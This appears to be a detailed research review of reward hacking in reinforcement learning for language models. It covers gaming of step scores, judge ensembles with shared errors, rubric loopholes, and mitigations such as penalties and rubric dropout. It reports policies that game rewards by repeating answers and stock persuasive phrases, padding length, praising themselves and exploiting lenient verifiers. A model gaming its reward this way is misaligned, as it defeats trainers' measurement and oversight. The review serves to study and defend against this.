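In all four training studies, models still gamed the step score when it was simply combined with a result score. The studies also suggest that neither length nor summation fully explains the gaming, because models gamed step scores that were averaged or compared turn by turn as well as those that were summed. The fixes that worked limited the reward for each step, reduced the weight of the step scores, or kept them out of the reward.

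The evidence is still narrow. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the common forms of gaming as reasoning without solving the problem, overly short steps, meaningless repetition, and right answers from faulty logic, but it cites only Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues for the list. The models in all four studies had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and three of the studies used only mathematics. A larger model might be better at finding loopholes, or it might solve enough problems properly that it gains less from exploiting them.

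A decisive comparison would train the same model on the result score alone, on a plain mixture of result and step scores, and on each of the main repairs, with several runs of each. Every method would get the same compute. The result-only runs would generate extra attempts with the compute that the other runs use to score steps, because extra attempts explain much of the gain in one of PROF's tests.

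It would also need a measure of reasoning that isn't part of any reward. People could read a sample of correct answers from every method, including the plain mixture. On a task like the access-control explanations, a program could compute exactly how faithful the reasoning is. The researchers would report this measure at regular intervals and for the final checkpoint, because reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse.

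The length of training matters as much. Cheng and colleagues' sums failed at step 25, but their minimum rule on step scores alone failed at step 270 and the doubled mixture at step 365. A run of 200 steps would have missed both later failures. The comparison should therefore continue well past the point where the plain mixture breaks down, with the stopping point fixed in advance. If a repaired step score still beat the result score alone at equal cost, on both right answers and sound reasoning, it would be worth including in the reward. If it only matched the result score alone, the trainer could drop the step scorer without hurting either measure.

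## Do different judges make different mistakes?

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Experiments since 2022 suggest that extra judges cancel much of the random error in a single judge's scores, but that policies still find outputs that most or all of the judges overrate.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes when a policy optimises the score of one reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in a pair the gold model would score higher. They then optimised against one of the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n answers,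 and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, the researchers used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to the same text. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

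best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If, for illustration, α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The second formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly.

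The researchers chose the first formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled because the original study gave no explicit formula for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

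The 2022 analysis also suggests why averaging several judges may not be enough. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true quality. An answer that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average. Averaging five judges with independent noise raises this to 0.83 points. Either way, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

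Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Averaging its scores with other judges' scores fixes this only if those judges learned something different about length.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

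In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a similar setup. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

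The ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, they improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, ranking answers by their mean score still led to over-optimisation, but ranking them by their lowest score from any model, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between models, did not.

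In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but ended it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which hurt performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward penalised disagreement. This suggests the policy trained on the mean was exploiting errors specific to individual reward models.

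The setup hides an important source of shared error, which is bias in the labels. The gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so any bias in the gold model counted as true quality. Human raters who overrate long or confident answers would pass that bias on to every reward model trained on their labels.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used a similar setup to compare ensembles of four reward models with a single model made by merging several specialised parts. The best versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores and took only as much compute to run as one reward model, but their scores also declined after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it may have shared their biases.

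### Reward models with separate pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined which sample of a large web corpus the model read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

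Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more on the outputs that optimisation selects. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and those from a different run gave them 2.35. Models from the same pretraining run therefore shared more of the first model's overrating.

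Ensembles of five reward models then chose among 64 summaries. A larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original policy. The chosen summary scored higher 90.0% of the time when the five models were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice.

The difference was greater in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for an assistant's replies. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy lets training exploit the reward more.

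| Source of the reward | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Separate pretraining prevented most of the decline, but pretraining five times takes a lot of compute. The larger reward model may also have scored outputs too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the evaluator instead, ensembles still performed better, but there were more signs of reward hacking.

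They also found five hacks that survived even with separate pretraining, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

| Task | Change under the ensemble | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Lists rose to about 50% of replies | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage shared with the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
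| News summaries, rewarded for factual accuracy | Length fell rapidly | None used |
| News summaries, rewarded for factual accuracy | Fewer summaries gave any numbers | None used |

For the Reddit summaries, the human labels probably contained a weak preference that training then exaggerated. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The five reward models also shared an architecture and a web corpus, and either could have contributed.

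Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about borderline cases better than about unfamiliar outputs, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They identified the hacks from changes in the outputs, without human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have been better.

### A panel from four developers

Models from different developers should vary more than copies of T5. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a panel on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers asked a judge model whether each solution was correct and used the logarithm of its probability of answering "yes" as the reward. With a small Qwen model as both policy and judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers.

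With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but late in training it again rose while accuracy fell. The policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most judges accepted.

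The averaging rule already gave fairly heavy weight to low scores. If three judges give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. A very low probability from even one judge would have reduced the policy's reward sharply, so the rising reward suggests that the judges seldom gave one.

The panel was still weaker than it could have been. One judge was the policy itself, and three of the four had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Using Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as the only judge had also led to falling accuracy. Larger judges might be harder to fool with stock phrases.

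### How much do errors overlap between model families?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

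The table shows how many percentage points different factors added to this agreement. The last row combines three of the study's regression coefficients.

| Factor | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Choosing judges from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in their mistakes. A trainer would naturally choose the most accurate judges, which may increase the overlap by more than that.

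A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to what a judge does in training. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If judges' errors are that correlated, a group of any size is worth at most about 1.5 independent judges. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in the human ratings looks like an error that all the models share.

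Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how such overlap affects a judge's marks. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

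Nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of models without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

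In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If that trend continues, individual judges will improve, but adding a second judge will help less.

Faulty questions explain some of the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and in some cases the test was at fault. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can reduce a panel's accuracy. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

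Confidence may not expose these errors either. In a test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was too small to show that they shared more wrong answers than they would by chance.

These tests all use fixed sets of questions and résumés, so they probably understate the risk from a policy whose training rewards it for exploiting errors that its judges share.

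### Adding a program to the panel

Stock phrases can't sway an answer matcher, but it can make other mistakes, such as rejecting a right answer in an unusual format, that a language model is less likely to make.

Rentschler and Roberts tested something close to this by showing the judge the correct answer for a small share of the training problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run, and with answers for 1% it declined only slightly. The correct answer appeared only in the judge's instructions, so nothing in the policy's input indicated which solutions would be checked against it.

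Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose that, without the answer, the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a wrong solution with persuasive phrases and 0.95 for one without them. The rewards differ by 0.04. With the answer, it might give 0.99 for a right solution and 0.001 for a wrong one, a difference of 6.9. If the judge had the answer to one problem in a hundred, that problem could outweigh all the others. Standard GRPO would remove much of this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step they chose to omit.

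In another experiment, they trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, using an exact-match check plus a judge's score for whether the passage supported the answer. Average accuracy on eight datasets was 57.0%, compared with 62.1% using the check alone, and one dataset accounted for almost two-thirds of the drop. But accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a test of whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it already knows. The judge added something that the exact-match check didn't measure, as the reward model did in HERO, but the experiment didn't test whether the combination resists gaming for longer.

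How the trainer combines the scores also matters. For the apology letters, a program could check the refund in each letter against the company's accounts and output 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the trainer averages this result with the scores of five judges. A letter with the wrong refund loses 1/6, or about 0.17. If its charm raises each judge's score by 0.3, it gains 0.25, which more than makes up for the loss. Gating the reward on the correct refund would prevent this, but the policy could still game the judges in letters that state the right amount.

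### A fair test of mixed panels

To find out whether a mixed panel resists gaming for longer at the same cost, researchers could train copies of one policy on school arithmetic with these sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | Members |
|---|---|
| Same-kind panel | Five copies of one judge, fine-tuned with different seeds |
| Panel of families | Judges from five developers |
| Mixed panel | Fewer judges, plus a program with the answers to 1% of the problems |
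| Large judge | One judge that uses the whole budget |
| Program alone | The same program and the same 1% of answers |

Each budget would have to cover computing, writing the program and obtaining the answers. Apart from the large one, the judges should also be about equally accurate on their own, because otherwise a panel could win just by having better members. The comparison should include the large judge because bigger reward models also reduced the decline in the 2022 experiments. Testing the program alone would show whether the judges contribute anything.

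As in the test proposed for step scores, each version would need several runs that continue well past the point where the same-kind panel fails, and accuracy on separate problems would be the reference score. The mixed panel would have to reach at least the same accuracy as the same-kind panel and hold it after the same-kind panel had collapsed. A later peak wouldn't be enough, since a policy that learns slowly also peaks late.

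The program has an advantage on arithmetic because it can check the whole answer. A second test could use the apology letters. The program would check only the refund, and human ratings of the letters would serve as the reference.

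## Do lists of criteria leave out what matters?

A program that checks only the refund in an apology letter ignores everything else about it. A rubric can cover much more, but someone still has to think of each criterion and write it down. Economists studied a similar problem in pay schemes long before language models existed.

### Strong rewards for part of a job

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, so a smaller bonus may serve the employer better.

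Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of task 1 is

B₁ − kB₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer values one more unit of task 1 and task 2, and k is how much of task 2 the employee drops for each extra unit of task 1. If both units are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the employer could measure both tasks. If a unit of task 2 is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero. When the employee dislikes risk, noisy measurements are another reason to keep the bonus small.

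The result depends on the tasks competing. If work on task 1 makes task 2 easier, k is negative and the formula calls for a larger bonus. The model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured output and that the employer knows k and B₂, which are hard to estimate for work that nobody measures. Holmström and Milgrom discuss another solution, giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

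The analogy between paid work and training is loose, because a language model doesn't tire or worry about its pay. But an answer has limited space, and sentences that satisfy a rubric leave less room for anything else. GRPO cancels any rescaling of rewards, so halving every reward wouldn't weaken the incentive to satisfy the rubric. To weaken it, the trainer has to penalise movement away from the original model more heavily or stop training sooner.

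### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked what happens if a system keeps optimising a proxy that omits some of what people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, raising any attribute uses up a shared resource, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the system settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering those attributes frees resources for the ones the proxy includes.

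Suppose an apology letter can have at most 100 words. The policy writes x words about facts that the rubric lists and y words about what happened to this customer. The letter's true value is √x + √y, but the rubric score rises only with x.

| Stage of training | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| No spare words left | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| Score at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

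At first the policy fills unused space and the letter improves. After that, it can add words to x only by cutting words from y, and the letter ends up worse than at the start. The loss is limited here because y can't fall below zero words and √0 is 0. If the true value were log x + log y, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give general conditions under which the loss has no limit.

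The paper's assumptions don't fit every omission. A true sentence takes no more words than a false one, so accuracy need not fall just because a rubric leaves it out. Trainers also stop long before a policy reaches the extreme. The paper's suggested remedies are to keep the omitted attributes near their starting values and to have people revise the proxy as the system runs.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

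An incomplete rubric is safe from gaming only in narrow cases. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy, such as a rubric, unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They prove that across all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

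The condition is so strict because a policy's expected reward is an average over everything it might do. Suppose three letters have these scores:

| Letter | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the letters correctly. But a policy that always writes B has a true reward of 2 and a proxy score of 1, while one that writes A half the time and C the other half averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

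The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but training won't necessarily make it. In this example, a policy that maximises the proxy always writes A, which is also the best letter. The definition also counts any reversal, however small, and useful unhackable proxies exist if the comparison covers only a finite set of policies. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for incomplete rubrics, but only experiments can show how much damage those rubrics do.

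### When the judge credits too much

A policy can game either the model that marks the criteria or the criteria themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, marked the criteria in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, marked them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided reference marks, which did not count toward the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

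Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If a letter gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges on the panel reject the credit for the criterion weighted 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. The measure is cautious because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one judge accepts it.

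| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points with the weak verifier in medicine.

The rate could also rise because real improvements run out, so that random false credits make up a larger share of new credits. HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, provides separate evidence that the policy got worse. With the weak verifier, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The drop erased about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text puts it at a quarter. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

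The panel's judges are language models too, so the researchers compared their marks with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 marks in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the strong verifier scored about 80, as good as the panel's members, who scored between 79 and 81. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two verifiers were only four to six points apart, yet training against them gave very different results, perhaps because the experts marked answers from older models that had never trained against either verifier.

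The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, although its instructions were to reject such answers. For example, it might credit a letter that stated only the amount of a refund when the criterion required both the amount and the date. In another 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria into single ones should help with either verifier.

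Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to notice when such a run stops improving, using only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compare how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. But the gap can't be used to find what the rubric omits, because the rubric is the target it is measured against.

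### Which flaws a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to see why a policy exploits one and not another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases one at a time. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

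The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with each feature in turn. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never found the bonus for blessings in the instruction task or for format in the medical task, perhaps because those features are rare there.

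To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. They compared the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds of finding it in poor ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
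| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy first exploited the features that already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforces these features along with the good work, so the policy earns the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order is the same in both tasks.

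Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the format bias spread more slowly. The format was also the hardest feature for Qwen3-4B to produce on request. It succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected how fast the format spread.

The medical policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

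These results suggest that a judge's most urgent flaws are preferences for features that good answers often have, such as length or thoroughness. These flaws are also easy to miss, because the first increase in such a feature looks like an improvement. Comparing outputs from different stages of training helps. Wang and colleagues built an agent that did this without seeing the planted bonus, and it placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases.

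### When the list itself is the problem

Even a strong verifier can't check for a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

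The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

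The reason may be that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Over training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

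*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one rubric from the same collection in full. It is for a question about the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. They include using the exact phrase "ligament laxity", adding a separate section on the upper age limit, and giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but a policy can score far more points by writing at length.

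This looks like the competition for space in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. They had instructions to rate conciseness and to place a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers made more false claims as they satisfied more of the criteria that reward content, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Factual correctness may therefore have fallen mostly because the answers made more claims. A patient would still read more false statements, but might value some of the extra information. No human readers compared the answers.

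The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 76% of the weight goes to content. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points. A stronger verifier also limited the harm. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Each setting was run only once, and the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is a correlation. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest retraining with more weight on avoiding errors, which would directly test whether the weights cause the decline.

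### Attacking the rubric before training

One fix is to look for loopholes before a policy can learn them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method in which one language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

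An attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

The researchers measured the quality of a rubric by how often it gave the better of two answers a higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly to 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. The best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write an answer, accuracy was 71.7%, so the concrete bad answers seem to matter. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

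The researchers then trained three small models with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a chat test that corrects for answer length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 33.6% with RubricArmor, 30.2% with the directly written rubrics and 28.9% before training, which suggests the gains don't come from longer answers. But the researchers didn't track exploitation during training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

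In the main experiments, the same underlying model served as the attacker, the judge of defects, the repairer and the reviewer. A defect that this model doesn't detect could pass through every stage, which is the shared-error problem again. An attacker writing a few answers may also miss loopholes that a policy would find over hundreds of updates.

### Changing the reward during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested revising the proxy along the way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested an automated version of this, called Dynalize, on counselling and creative writing. The main reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, so the experiment doesn't directly test repairing a rubric. But Dynalize's penalties are written criteria for things to avoid, a kind that Mahmoud and colleagues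 found to be scarce.

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a step triggers it.

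The table gives scores on outside benchmarks. "Late average" covers the checkpoints between steps 150 and 200, the end of training.

| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Preference score only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

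In counselling, the model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have favoured the method. A different judge, Kimi K3, found a similar late difference, 4.05 against 3.59.

Nobody would have listed these habits in advance. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge that reads replies one at a time has little reason to mark it down.

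Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference model on about 15,000 pairs of answers that illustrated the habits they had found. The policy gamed the new model too, mostly in different ways. Penalties written during training can target new habits, but only after those habits have appeared in the answers. The penalties also depend on a judge to detect the habits, and the policy may learn to get around that judge as well.

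Rubric Dropout keeps the criteria as written but removes a random share f of them from each rubric at each training step. It scores all attempts at the same prompt on the remaining criteria, so a trick that satisfies a single criterion earns a reward only some of the time.

Suppose one attempt leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 10, so its standard deviation is 5, compared with about 1.6 for the second. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout reduces every criterion's average contribution by the same proportion, so it can't make up for a criterion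 missing from the rubric.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score answers on separate benchmarks. These are Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Criteria used | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half at each step | 31.5% | 30.1% |
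| Science | All | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half at each step | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Nearly all settings ran only once. In medicine, the 4-billion-parameter model ran twice with half the criteria dropped, averaging 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% in the run without dropout. The 2-point medical gain in the table could therefore be luck, but the 7-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

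Many rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria test for nearly the same thing and the trainer drops each independently with a probability of 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so all three disappear 50% of the time. It raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. But the 2.8-point gain came from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

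Stopping training at the peak would have helped the science policy more than dropout did. The policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5% near step 200, about ten points above the dropout policy's later average. Holmström and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives when part of a job goes unmeasured, and stopping early is one way to weaken them. But the trainer needs a score from outside the reward to know when to stop.

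## What extra signals cost, and when they pay

A trainer has to pay the people who read the apology letters, and every extra judge, criterion or step score takes computing power, a designer's time or both. The trainer could spend the same money on more attempts at the same tasks, so an extra signal is worth adding only if it improves the model more than those attempts would.

### Counting labels and calls

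Suppose a company trains on 1,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each and ten steps in each attempt. If the prompts have known answers, a program can mark all 8,000 attempts using only those 1,000 answers. Marking every step takes 1,000 × 8 × 10 = 80,000 labels. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that this gap widens as solutions get longer.

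In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a person took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to choose the better of two answers, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per choice. If labeling a step cost the same, 80,000 step labels would cost between $8,000 and $56,000, though a step in a hard proof may take longer to judge. A language model can do some of this work. On 116 samples in the *OVM* study, GPT-4's labels agreed with each of three people's labels 86% to 87% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 88% to 91% of the time.

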